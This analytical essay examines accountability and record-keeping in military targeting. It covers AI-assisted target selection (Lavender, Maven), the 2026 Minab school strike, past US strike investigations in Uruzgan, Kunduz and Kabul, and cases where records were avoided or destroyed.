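The best-known account of hurried approvals concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspects. One officer described his role as a "stamp of approval". Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

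The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its systems were merely tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. The figures come from anonymous sources, and outsiders have no logs to check them against.

If the figures are right, an officer working without a break could approve 180 targets an hour, about 18 of them by mistake. Checking that the person was male would catch few of these mistakes, since a wrongly marked civilian could easily be a man.

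As with the Patriot crews, recording names would probably do little to improve such quick decisions, but a log with accurate times could be valuable evidence. An officer who took 20 seconds while colleagues took ten minutes might be careless. If everyone took 20 seconds, investigators should ask who set the pace and who decided that checking the person's sex was enough, because the most important person to identify might be someone who approved no individual target.

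### Two thousand targets in 96 hours

The American figure for Iran, 2,000 targets in 96 hours, comes from a more formal source, a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the officer gave the declaration in June 2026 for a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. The officer stated that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to the work in Maven behind these attacks.

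According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Besides suggesting targets, it identified which unit was best placed to attack and generated options for how to do it. An approver could therefore receive the target, the weapon and the plan from the same system.

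Over 96 hours (5,760 minutes), the command as a whole hit one target every 2.9 minutes on average. The time each approver had per target depends on how many approvers were working.

| Approvers on duty at any time | Average time per target | Targets per approver in a 12-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 minutes | 250 |
| 5 | 14 minutes | 50 |
| 20 | 58 minutes | 12 or 13 |
| 50 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 5 |

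The first day was busier, with more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours according to Just Security, reportedly ten times what the military could process before Maven. At that rate, each time in the table would be halved, and 20 approvers would have had about 29 minutes per target.

These averages cannot show how carefully anyone reviewed a target. The Pentagon has not said how many people held engagement authority. The 96 hours also cover the attacks themselves, and commanders may have approved many of the targets days or weeks earlier. A commander might give a single approval for a large base whose buildings planners had listed as 12 targets. But approvers have other work to do, and an average of an hour could mean 30 seconds for some targets and half a day for others.

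Some reporting suggests that preparation was hurried. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter hostile to the administration, relays a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. According to that investigation, staff used Maven to build and vet proposed target lists in minutes, work that used to take hours.

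Careful approval is possible even at a high rate of attack. To spend 30 minutes on each of 2,000 targets in 96 hours, a force would need 11 approvers on duty at all times. To spend two hours on each, it would need 42. A large military could find that many officers, but it would have to delegate engagement authority to more junior people, and the senior commander's name would be on the delegation instead of the individual attacks.

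### The school in Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war and of this rush. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which shows that a wall separated the two at some point between 2013 and 2016. According to Just Security, the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls, and anyone could have recognised it as a civilian building from publicly available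 satellite images.

The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a military investigation had made a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible for the attack. Officials were more guarded in public. Airwars notes that as of June the United States had not formally admitted harming civilians, though it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a base there. In May the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said the inquiry was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile site (Iran International, *CENTCOM chief says Iran school was on active missile site*, 2026). A school on the other side of the wall would not be a lawful target even if missiles were nearby.

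The mistake seems to have begun years earlier. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as part of the military installation, and Central Command officers reportedly used that label to set the coordinates without checking it against current images. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019. The analyst recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders.

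If so, the approver may have had little reason to suspect a school was there, and it would be more useful to name the people who should have updated the database and connected the two systems.

Later reporting makes the approvers look more at fault. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the platform used to develop targets had built-in alerts to re-verify old intelligence.

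### Whether AI had a part

Some early accounts denied that AI was to blame. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. A Lawfare commentary likewise blamed a deeply flawed process for selecting targets.

Officials involved in the internal review, however, listed overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with outdated intelligence and staffing cuts, according to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the attack. Some personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so in Minab. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and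 that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company later added a feature that looks for inconsistencies human reviewers have missed.

If staff checked less because they assumed Maven would catch bad data, they made the same kind of error as Skitka's students, who missed events when the aid gave no prompt. Ignoring the platform's alerts would be a different failure, because the software gave a correct warning and people overrode it. Both could have happened. The alerts may have concerned the age of the intelligence across many targets, while staff expected Maven to find a specific contradiction at this one.

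Naming would help differently in the two cases. If the pilots' results carry over, an analyst who feels responsible for a target might check it even without an alert. When there is an alert, a log can record who decided to override it.

### No official finding on the approver

The military has not published a finding that names anyone who approved the strike. A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a version of the findings to the command in April, but the Pentagon has not named that general either. Cohen reported that by early July, leaders had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike, and only a few officers could see what the investigators had learned from interviews. A US official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay came from the need to examine failures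 going back years.

In July, members of Congress demanded the findings, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. President Trump told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." In October, DeCamp (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* that Pentagon officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections. In mid-November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) had to rely on the available evidence to examine whether the attack violated the law of war in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*.

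The only people publicly named are therefore the two destroyer officers whom Iranian embassies accused. A full internal record of who approved the target may exist, but the children's families have not yet benefited from it.

### The military's reply

The military answers that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a statement quoted in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*, and adds that AI can reduce work that took hours or days to seconds. Under US doctrine, commanders decide whether to strike a target and must distinguish military objects from civilian ones. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven project, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder.

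The reply states the law correctly. A commander cannot escape responsibility by pointing to Maven, and several bills in Congress would reinforce this. But the reply doesn't establish that the commander had the time or information to make a real decision. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses similarly told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

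The reply would be more convincing if the military also recorded who made the decisions that determine how much an approver can know. If Cohen's sources are right, somebody decided to go ahead without rechecking old intelligence. The platform could have required that person to sign a waiver for each target with an outdated entry, giving the age of the latest image and a reason not to get a new one. The waiver for Minab would have listed imagery about seven years old. A commander in a hurry might still have signed it, but investigators would know who had accepted the risk, and the approver would have seen that nobody had looked at the site recently.

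A single waiver covering 1,000 targets would defeat the purpose, and so would a system that raised so many alerts that officers dismissed them by habit. Palantir's new feature also carries this second risk. The military could check for habitual dismissal by recording how long people spend on each alert and how often they dismiss one, and by planting a few false entries to see whether anyone catches them.

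## What recordings showed after the Uruzgan, Kunduz and Kabul strikes

The Pentagon has not released its Minab findings, but much more is public about three earlier American attacks that killed civilians, in Uruzgan in 2010, Kunduz in 2015 and Kabul in 2021. In each case, people watched the target for more than an hour before anyone fired. Investigators later questioned them and could compare their answers with whatever records the military's systems had kept.

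### Three vehicles in Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team landed with 30 Afghan soldiers and police near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province where they expected to find a Taliban bomb factory. Intercepted radio messages suggested that the Taliban were gathering to attack them. The crew of an American gunship noticed vehicles a few miles to the north, driving towards the village. A Predator drone also began watching the vehicles and continued alone when the gunship ran low on fuel.

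The drone's crew interpreted its video from an air base in Nevada. Image analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and sent the crew typed chat messages. The pilot spoke by radio to the team's air controller in Khod, who worked alongside the ground commander. The commander had the authority to approve an attack but could not see the vehicles.

At 08:46, after the crew had watched for almost four hours, two helicopters authorised by the ground commander destroyed all three vehicles. The passengers were unarmed civilians from the Hazara minority, travelling together for safety through Taliban territory. Elders from their villages named 23 dead, while the US military counted 15 or 16.

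Major General Timothy McHale's investigation file is about 2,000 pages long and includes 57 interviews. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) contains the official transcript of the drone crew's conversations, which the Los Angeles Times obtained through a freedom of information request.

### How two children became one adolescent

At 05:36 a screener typed that at least one child was near one of the vehicles. When a crew member read this out, the sensor operator, who controlled the drone's camera, swore and asked where. The pilot asked why the screener hadn't written "possible child", and complained that the screeners were quick to report children but not rifles.

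The screeners then reported two children, but the pilot told the controller in Khod about "two possible children". Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory that cites McHale's file page by page, points out that the screeners' messages did not contain the word "possible". The pilot told McHale that the crew added it when they were unsure of something a screener had reported.

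The warning reached Khod within two minutes, but in a weaker form, and it weakened again two hours later. At 07:38 the pilot reported 21 "military-aged males", no females and two possible children. The controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. Without consulting the screeners, the sensor operator guessed that they were about twelve, and the pilot reported them as "potential adolescents". The screeners agreed, then reduced the number to one. The controller promised to tell the ground commander, adding that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, observes that the wording changed during this exchange although nothing on the ground had.

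Another warning never reached Khod. By about 07:10 the vehicles had turned west, away from the team, and the crew wondered whether they were "flanking", or circling to attack from another side. The main screener typed that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far away to be flanking anyone. A crew member replied that it was too soon to tell. The pilot had already told the controller that the crew couldn't tell whether the vehicles were flanking or leaving, but he did not mention the screener's conclusion. He later explained that he had made what he thought was the safest call for the soldiers on the ground.

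### The lawyer who advised against a strike

Others at the special operations headquarters in Kandahar, which was responsible for the team, also had doubts. At 05:36, the night-shift officer recorded in the mission log that the drone had identified 43 to 55 people "carrying weapons", although the crew had told the controller about only one possible rifle. The officer entered nothing more for the next two hours.

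After the morning shift arrived, an officer fetched the headquarters' lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, who read the chat messages and watched the video. Cowan saw no sign of hostile intent, and the vehicles were moving away from the team. He also reasoned that if the screeners could recognise a child on such poor video, the child must be fairly young. He advised against an airstrike, and the headquarters decided to have other helicopters stop the vehicles so troops could search them.

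The ground commander knew nothing about this plan. He told McHale that between 08:20 and 08:30 he had reported to headquarters that he was about to clear the attack. The captain on duty in Kandahar insisted that headquarters would have stopped him if he had. The team's written reports should have shown whether he did, but the transcripts McHale's investigators received ended at 06:50, and nobody explained why.

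McHale had an almost complete record of the drone crew, who neither approved the attack nor fired, but he could not establish whether the man who approved it had told his superiors.

### Where the record contradicted the witnesses

Several officers gave accounts that the surviving records did not support. Colonel Gus Benton, who commanded the next headquarters up, had telephoned Kandahar to press for a strike because he believed the vehicles were closing in on Khod. An investigator pointed out that an icon on the drone video showed them heading south-west. "Well I missed that," Benton replied. The gunship's commander described a reluctance to fire that, according to Geographical Imaginations, is not evident in the transcript. A sergeant who read the chat messages into the record maintained that the children had only ever been described as "possible", but none of the messages he read used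 the word.

All three versions made the attack look more reasonable or the witness look less eager for it. They may have been honest mistakes, but without the recordings McHale would have had little basis for questioning them.

Somebody reported seeing women in the wreckage within six minutes of the strike, and children within 25. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), two command posts waited 12 hours to report likely civilian casualties, although their orders required them to do so immediately.

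McHale concluded that the crew had ignored or downplayed evidence that the vehicles were not an attacking force, and that the command posts had failed to analyse the situation. According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), the ground commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders of a battalion and a brigade, and admonished two junior officers. A reprimand usually ends an officer's career, according to the Los Angeles Times. McHale found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement.

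### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired for half an hour on a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). The gunship was supporting US special forces and Afghan troops, and was meant to hit an insurgent-controlled building about 400 metres away.

MSF had given US officials the hospital's correct coordinates, and the military had entered them in its no-strike database. But the crew could not readily access that database in the air, according to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, said that the gunship's electronic systems had also malfunctioned in flight, so the crew could not send video or exchange electronic messages. The crew searched for a building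 that fit a description from the Afghan forces, and the hospital roughly matched it. Campbell acknowledged that they remained "fixated" on the description despite some contradictory evidence.

The aircrew in the Kunduz strike were not sure they had the right building. *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016) reports that they circled for more than an hour and repeatedly asked the special forces team to confirm the target. But the team's air controller could not see the building. The aircraft's commander eventually relented and ordered the crew to fire.

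The crew could see the building but did not know what it was, and the controller was confirming a target he could not see. In a log, those requests and answers could still look like careful checking. Requiring the ground team to confirm every target under a named login would have changed little. A rule that the person confirming must state what they could see, or that someone must check the no-strike list before answering, would have helped more.

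The timings also show a failure to stop the attack quickly. The crew opened fire at about 02:08. From 02:19 MSF staff were telling US officials that the hospital was under attack, and the charity counted 18 attempts to call or text American and Afghan authorities. Their messages passed through several levels of command before the special forces commander realised what the gunship was firing at and stopped it at about 02:38. Roughly 19 of the 30 minutes of firing therefore came after the first call. Whoever approved the attack did not cause that delay, and a record of the approval alone would not show it.

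### Sixteen people without names

US forces first said that the strike might have damaged a medical facility near its target. The investigation established that the crew had mistakenly aimed at the hospital itself. In U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015), Campbell said that the military had "failed to meet our own high standards". The investigation found at least 30 deaths. MSF later raised the figure to 42, including 14 of its staff (Doctors Without Borders, 2016).

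The investigators, led by three generals from outside Afghanistan, interviewed more than 65 witnesses and identified 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct might deserve punishment. Commanders removed one officer from command and gave others reprimands, counselling or retraining, but sent nobody to a court martial. U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016) explains that censors removed the service members' names from the released file, partly because some still served in the kinds of unit that the 1999 law on withholding names covers. The patients' families did not know whom the commanders had punished.

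Campbell concluded that some of the 16 had broken the law of armed conflict, but did not find that they had committed a war crime, because they had not known they were attacking a hospital. The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) notes that this conflicts with some interpretations of international law, and many lawyers think a sufficiently reckless attack can count as wilful.

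A defence lawyer could cite the crew's hour of recorded questions as evidence of care, but a prosecutor could use the same hour to argue that the crew knew they might have the wrong building and fired anyway. A crew that had fired without asking anything would have left less evidence of recklessness.

Because of what the file showed, the military now loads the no-strike list into aircraft systems before take-off, so that crews depend less on communications in flight.

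### The white Toyota in Kabul

The recordings that first undermined the official account of the Kabul strike came from outside the military. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and many Afghans at Kabul airport, US forces followed a white Toyota around the city for about eight hours and then destroyed it with a missile. They said they had stopped an imminent attack by the Islamic State's Afghan branch. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called the strike "righteous".

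The New York Times then traced the car's movements, partly with security-camera footage from the office of the American aid group where the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked. The footage showed him and his colleagues loading containers of water. A week later General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, acknowledged that the strike, which had killed three men and seven children, was a mistake and said he was fully responsible for it.

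Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, reviewed the Kabul strike. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in AFG* (2021), he interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who had been directly involved, and reconstructed the events without relying on earlier reviews. The department classified his report. Said told reporters that confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes) and poor communication had contributed to the mistake, but that nobody had broken the law. He also said that the drone video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, but that the child would have been easy to miss at the time.

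The Times later sued for more records. In January 2022 it published the military's drone footage, and a year later it reported on 66 pages of investigation documents. The documents showed that analysts had reported possible civilian casualties within minutes of the strike, and that within about three hours they believed at least three children had died. Milley made his "righteous strike" remark three days after that. The military already had evidence by then that civilians had died, whether or not he had seen the analysts' assessment.

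The Pentagon punished nobody. McKenzie publicly took responsibility, as supporters of named approval want commanders to do, but he faced no formal consequences.

### The three files compared

| | Uruzgan, 2010 | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the military recorded | The drone crew's conversations, chat messages, video | The crew's requests for confirmation, times of firing and of calls | Drone video, analysts' reports |
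| What was missing | The ground team's reports after 06:50, two hours of the headquarters log | Video and messages that the gunship could not send | Much of the report, which the public has not seen |
| Who approved, and on what information | A ground commander who could not see the vehicles, on radio reports and intercepts | A ground team that could not see the building, on a description | The commander of a strike cell, on video and intelligence reports |
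| First official account | No casualty report for 12 hours | Possible damage to a facility near the target | A strike that prevented an attack |
| What the evidence corrected | The vehicles were leaving, and screeners had reported children | The crew had aimed at the hospital | The driver was an aid worker |
| Penalties | Four reprimands, two admonishments | Administrative measures, no trials | None |

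In both Uruzgan and Kunduz, the people with authority to approve the attack could not see the target, and those who could see it lacked information that the approvers or their headquarters had.

### Why failures cannot measure prevention

The crews presumably knew the military was recording them. In Uruzgan, one drone crew member passed on a request to clear the data from the screen so that somebody could save a clean image if the armed suspects turned out to be children. The crew still misjudged the vehicles, so recording does not prevent every mistake of this kind.

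The Uruzgan, Kunduz and Kabul strikes cannot show how many mistakes recording prevents, because all three were attacks that went wrong. Suppose 100 attacks would have gone wrong without recordings, and knowing about the recordings made crews careful enough to avoid 60 of these errors. Investigators would open 40 files, each with a recording of an attack that went wrong. If recording had prevented nothing, they would open 100 files that looked much the same. To tell these situations apart, a researcher would need records of the attacks that people called off, or a comparison with crews who were not being recorded.

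Holder raises the possibility that expecting a review can make things worse. Minutes after the gunship's crew reported the vehicles, the controller in Khod called them "bad" and said his side would have to work on getting enough evidence to attack. A little later he said he was "pretty sure" they were covered. Holder argues that the team and the drone crew had already decided they wanted an attack and spent the next hours looking for whatever would make it permissible, mainly weapons, men of fighting age and movements that looked tactical. When the crew could see no weapons, the pilot assumed the men had hidden them in their clothes.

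If Holder is right, the crew behaved like the people in Tetlock's experiment who stated a position and then collected reasons for it. Holder does not accuse the crew of knowing the passengers were civilians, and acknowledges that one incident cannot show how common this behaviour is.

The same rules also delayed the attack. At about five in the morning the controller wanted to destroy the vehicles, but he needed someone to identify weapons first. The ground commander then waited for hours to see what the vehicles would do, which suggests he wasn't only looking for permission to attack. The need to justify the attack gave everyone nearly four hours to discover their mistake. McHale thought the crew's inaccurate reports and the command posts' poor analysis wasted that time.

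### Blaming the people on the tape

The Uruzgan transcript makes it easy to blame the drone crew, who are crude and plainly eager to attack. Holder's *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations* attributes this partly to how the military made the transcript. It combines an intercom recording, which captured everything the crew said to one another, with a radio recording, which captured other people only when they used the crew's channel. It therefore omits what the ground commander said to the controller beside him, and what officers in Kandahar said to each other as they watched the same video. Authors and film-makers have quoted the crew at length, while dozens of people with more control over the outcome hardly appear.

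The transcript does not reliably identify even the people it covers. Two sensor operators worked during the incident because the shift changed, and the transcript labels both the same way, so a reader might not know which of them was responsible for a remark.

The official investigators also disagreed about the crew. Brigadier General Robert Otto of the Air Force examined the crew's conduct separately and thought McHale had overstated its importance. *US Air Force Statement on Civilian Casualty Incident* (2010) likewise described failures by both ground and air units. McHale was an Army general criticising an Air Force crew, and Otto was reviewing his own service, so each man's service stood to gain from his conclusion.

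Yet the official penalties extended beyond the people nearest the machine, further than the idea of a moral crumple zone might suggest. McHale listed ineffective command posts as a cause along with the crew, and McChrystal reprimanded battalion and brigade leaders. The crew came to stand for the whole disaster mostly in books and films.

Some of the misunderstanding was collective. Early that morning the ground commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution. By the time his request reached the helicopter base, it had become a report of troops already in contact with the enemy. One of the pilots radioed that up to 50 Taliban with heavy weapons were manoeuvring on the team. The drone crew had no part in this error. It could arise without anyone lying, if each person passed on the message with a little more certainty than they had received it.

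Not everyone misread the situation. The screeners thought the vehicles were leaving, and Cowan thought there were insufficient grounds for a strike, though they had access to much of the same evidence as the people who got it wrong. The pilot chose not to pass on the screeners' conclusion, and Benton did not check a map before pressing for an attack. Those were individual faults, though the way the military had organised its communications made them far more damaging. If the screeners could have spoken directly to the controller, the pilot's choice would have mattered much less.

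### Reading a transcript when you know the ending

Everyone who reads the Uruzgan transcript today knows that there were women and children in the vehicles. The lines about children therefore stand out, while long discussions of river crossings and punctures are easy to skim. Reviewers of a strike have the same difficulty ignoring a known outcome as the people in a 1975 study by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. He told them how an obscure nineteenth-century war had ended, and they judged that ending more likely than people who had not been told did. They largely failed to ignore what they knew when he asked them to.

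Readers can also misunderstand the words themselves. A minute before the helicopters attacked, the sensor operator told a colleague, "Remember, Killchain!" The crew's safety observer told McHale's investigators that crews typed "kill chain" into the chat room to stop people posting irrelevant messages. To an outsider the remark sounds like an eager call to finish the job, and the journalist Andrew Cockburn, in *Kill Chain*, presented it as a reminder to focus on the business at hand. Holder adds that the public has no audio of the conversation, so outsiders can't tell whether the exclamation mark belongs there.

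The ground commander also had information beyond the drone crew's remarks. Soldiers at his checkpoints reported that women and children were leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign of an impending attack. He could hear gunfire to the south, and intercepted messages referred to fighters gathering. All this gave him some reason to fear that the Taliban were surrounding his team, though he was wrong about the three vehicles.

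A military could measure how much hindsight distorts these judgments by removing the endings from several transcripts, mixing the disasters with strikes that hit armed fighters, and asking experienced officers which strikes had gone wrong. If they couldn't tell, swearing and eagerness are probably common in successful strikes too, and reviewers should give them less weight. Holder recommends that states release records of uneventful strikes, which would let outsiders run the same test.

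People raised objections before anyone fired, so hindsight cannot explain them. The screeners typed their messages about the children three hours before the attack, Cowan gave his advice while the passengers were still alive, and the Kunduz crew asked their questions before firing. In Uruzgan, the vehicles were about five and a half kilometres from Khod when the gunship crew first saw them and about fifteen kilometres away when the helicopters struck, which anyone with a map could have checked that morning.

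The Kabul strike is harder to judge. According to Said, the child appeared briefly on the video, and reviewers could find the moment because they knew what to look for. An analyst who missed the child is easier to excuse than the pilot in Uruzgan, who read the screener's doubts and did not pass them on.

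## Whether people stop recording when records can be used against them

The Uruzgan drone crew might reasonably feel that the tape did them more harm than good, since the ground commander left investigators much less to check. Another officer could conclude that leaving fewer records is safer. Whether it is safer depends largely on what happens to people whose records are missing.

### What a missing record costs

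Suppose an officer has approved a doubtful strike, expects an inquiry and can decide whether a full record survives. The officer thinks there is a 70% chance that the record would clear them and a 30% chance that it would end their career. If losing their career counts as a harm of 100, keeping the record has an expected harm of 30. Without the record, investigators still have a 10% chance of proving fault from other evidence, which is an expected harm of 10. The military may also punish the officer for the missing record, but it accepts an excuse half the time.

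| Penalty for a missing record | Expected cost of having no record | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | No record |
| 20 | 20 | No record |
| 40 | 30 | Equal |
| 60 | 40 | Keep the record |
| 100 | 60 | Keep the record |

Keeping a record becomes the better choice once the penalty for a missing one exceeds 40. If the military punished only one missing record in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 200, and few armies would punish a missing record twice as harshly as a wrongful strike.

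The decision to keep a record also depends on how likely the officer thinks it is to be incriminating. An officer who sees only a 5% chance of incrimination would keep the record even if nobody punished gaps. After seeing dead children on the screen, the same officer might put the chance at 90%, and then only a penalty above 160 for a gap would make deletion the worse choice. Getting people to start recording before a strike is therefore much easier than stopping them from deleting the record afterwards.

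Officers don't really calculate like this, and many keep records because they think they should. The arithmetic only shows which way self-interest pushes them.

### Talon Anvil's cameras

The most direct allegation that a unit avoided recording concerns Talon Anvil, a secret American cell that ran much of the air war against the Islamic State. According to The Week's summary of the original *NYT* reporting, the cell worked in three shifts from plain offices in Iraq and Syria. The highest-ranking enlisted Delta Force soldier on duty could order a strike.

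People who had worked with the cell told The New York Times that it frequently sidestepped procedures meant to protect civilians. The newspaper reported that personnel pointed drone cameras away from targets shortly before a strike hit, which prevented video evidence from being collected (quoted in Common Dreams, 2021). If so, they avoided recording the target when the footage was most likely to incriminate them. Such a gap is also hard to punish, because the operator can usually give an innocent reason for looking elsewhere, such as checking whether anyone was approaching.

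The Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* disputed the newspaper's picture of such units and stressed the differences between how American and Russian forces fight. Nobody outside the military has established how often the cameras turned away. If the military kept data on where each camera pointed, it could find out by comparing cells and checking whether cameras were off the target more often in strikes that later led to allegations of civilian deaths.

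### The Baghuz file that stayed open

The Times also reported that Talon Anvil ordered the 18 March 2019 strike near Baghuz, Syria, which killed about 70 people, according to an initial assessment. In this case a record existed. An analyst watching drone video at an air operations centre in Qatar typed "Who dropped that?" into a secure chat, according to GIJN's *How the NYT’s Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths*. But Just Security's *Centcom’s Full Statement on Baghuz Strike* notes that US Central Command first publicly acknowledged the strikes in November 2021, after the Times sent it its findings.

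General Michael Garrett then reviewed the case with a committee of 20 people, who examined 124 documents, 25 reports and 29 hours of video. U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022) summarises his findings. Units had submitted both the initial review and the investigation report late. Nobody had completed the administrative steps to close the case, so it was still open three years after the strike and never appeared in the reports to Congress.

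Garrett found no evidence that anyone had done this to conceal the strike, and no violation of the law of war. He concluded that the ground commander had repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were in the area and had relied, through no fault of his own, on inaccurate data. A critic quoted by Common Dreams (2022) rejected the finding that reports were merely late, saying that the people who had worked on the case believed "there was no reporting". Human Rights Watch (2022) also criticised the review.

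Even on Garrett's account, the incentive to meet deadlines was weak. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said he was disappointed that they were missed, but the Pentagon disciplined nobody over the strike, according to an Associated Press report in The Independent. An officer who wanted to hide a strike from Congress could conclude from Baghuz that leaving a form unfinished works about as well as destroying a video and is much easier to explain.

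### The server that investigators asked for

British special forces lost data that military police had specifically told them to preserve. Under Operation Northmoor, the police were investigating 675 allegations about British operations in Afghanistan, including claims of unlawful killings. They wanted a copy of a special forces server, which the Afghanistan inquiry now calls ITS1. The BBC reported that the police agreed to wait while a contractor moved the server's contents to a new system, as long as nobody altered or deleted anything. A special forces staff officer accepted this condition in writing, according to the same report.

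In 2016 the contractor nevertheless ran a program that permanently erases deleted files, which specialists can often recover until something overwrites them. The contractor said that erasing them made the move faster. Major Jason Wright, who led the murder investigation, wrote in his log that the erasure was either an error or a deliberate attempt to keep the data from the police. He also noted that headquarters staff had wiped a laptop in 2010, the day before military police could collect it for an earlier investigation.

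Forces News' *Royal Military Police told to 'take no action'* reports that in January 2017 the senior investigating officer wanted to recover the server immediately. A week later he reported being told to take no action on either the recovery or the deletion. The police therefore did not investigate those responsible for the erasure at the time.

The inquiry's lawyer left open whether this was a cover-up or a migration error. Declassified UK reported that a special forces witness said he had not known the data was relevant to the allegations. The Ministry of Defence told the BBC that it supported the inquiry and would await the outcome before commenting further. A lawyer for the military police said their investigators had done their utmost in difficult circumstances. But *Military police investigator accuses senior officers of obstructing SAS murder inquiry* (Overton, 2026) reports one investigator's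 allegation that senior officers prevented the police from examining key evidence.

The files may have survived anyway. The ministry had said that no back-up drives existed, but the inquiry received information about their location and seized drives holding terabytes of the server's data from special forces sites, according to the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan's *Chair's update* (2025). The BBC reported that the back-ups probably predate the erasure. Specialists were still examining the server data in March 2026.

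A ministry can also delay an inquiry by producing a large number of documents late. *SAS war crimes inquiry faces another setback* (Barker, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence unexpectedly revealed 97 million more documents, of which it thought around 1,200 might be relevant. The ministry apologised for the delay in explaining them.

Some British evidence counts against the theory that people stop recording. After the raids, soldiers photographed the sites and the dead. The Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan's *Inquiry Newsletter Update March 2026* (2026) explains that experts in ballistics, pathology and blood patterns are using the photographs to test the official written accounts. They are also checking whether the same weapon appears at more than one raid, which could mean that soldiers planted it beside people they had killed. If some of these killings were unlawful,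 the units involved still kept taking pictures. They may have been required to, or may have expected the pictures to support their reports.

### Messages that deleted themselves

On 15 March 2025, about two hours before American forces began attacking the Houthis in Yemen, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the strike times and aircraft types to a group on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The group had 19 members, including a journalist whom the national security adviser had added by mistake. US law required Hegseth to forward a complete copy of such messages to an official account within 20 days.

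The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that neither he nor his office had done so. Staff took screenshots of his phone on 27 March, within the 20-day deadline, but the app had already deleted the strike messages because a member of the group had set them to expire. The messages disappeared within 12 days, so the deadline did little to preserve them. The investigators had to rely partly on the copy that *The Atlantic* had published, because the Pentagon refused to give them a fuller transcript it had received from the White House.

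Hegseth declined an interview and did not hand over his phone, but said in a written statement that he had the authority to declassify the details and that none of them endangered troops. A Pentagon lawyer said pressing work and travel had prevented him from saving all the messages. The lawyer supplied no documents to support this, so the investigators left it out of their findings.

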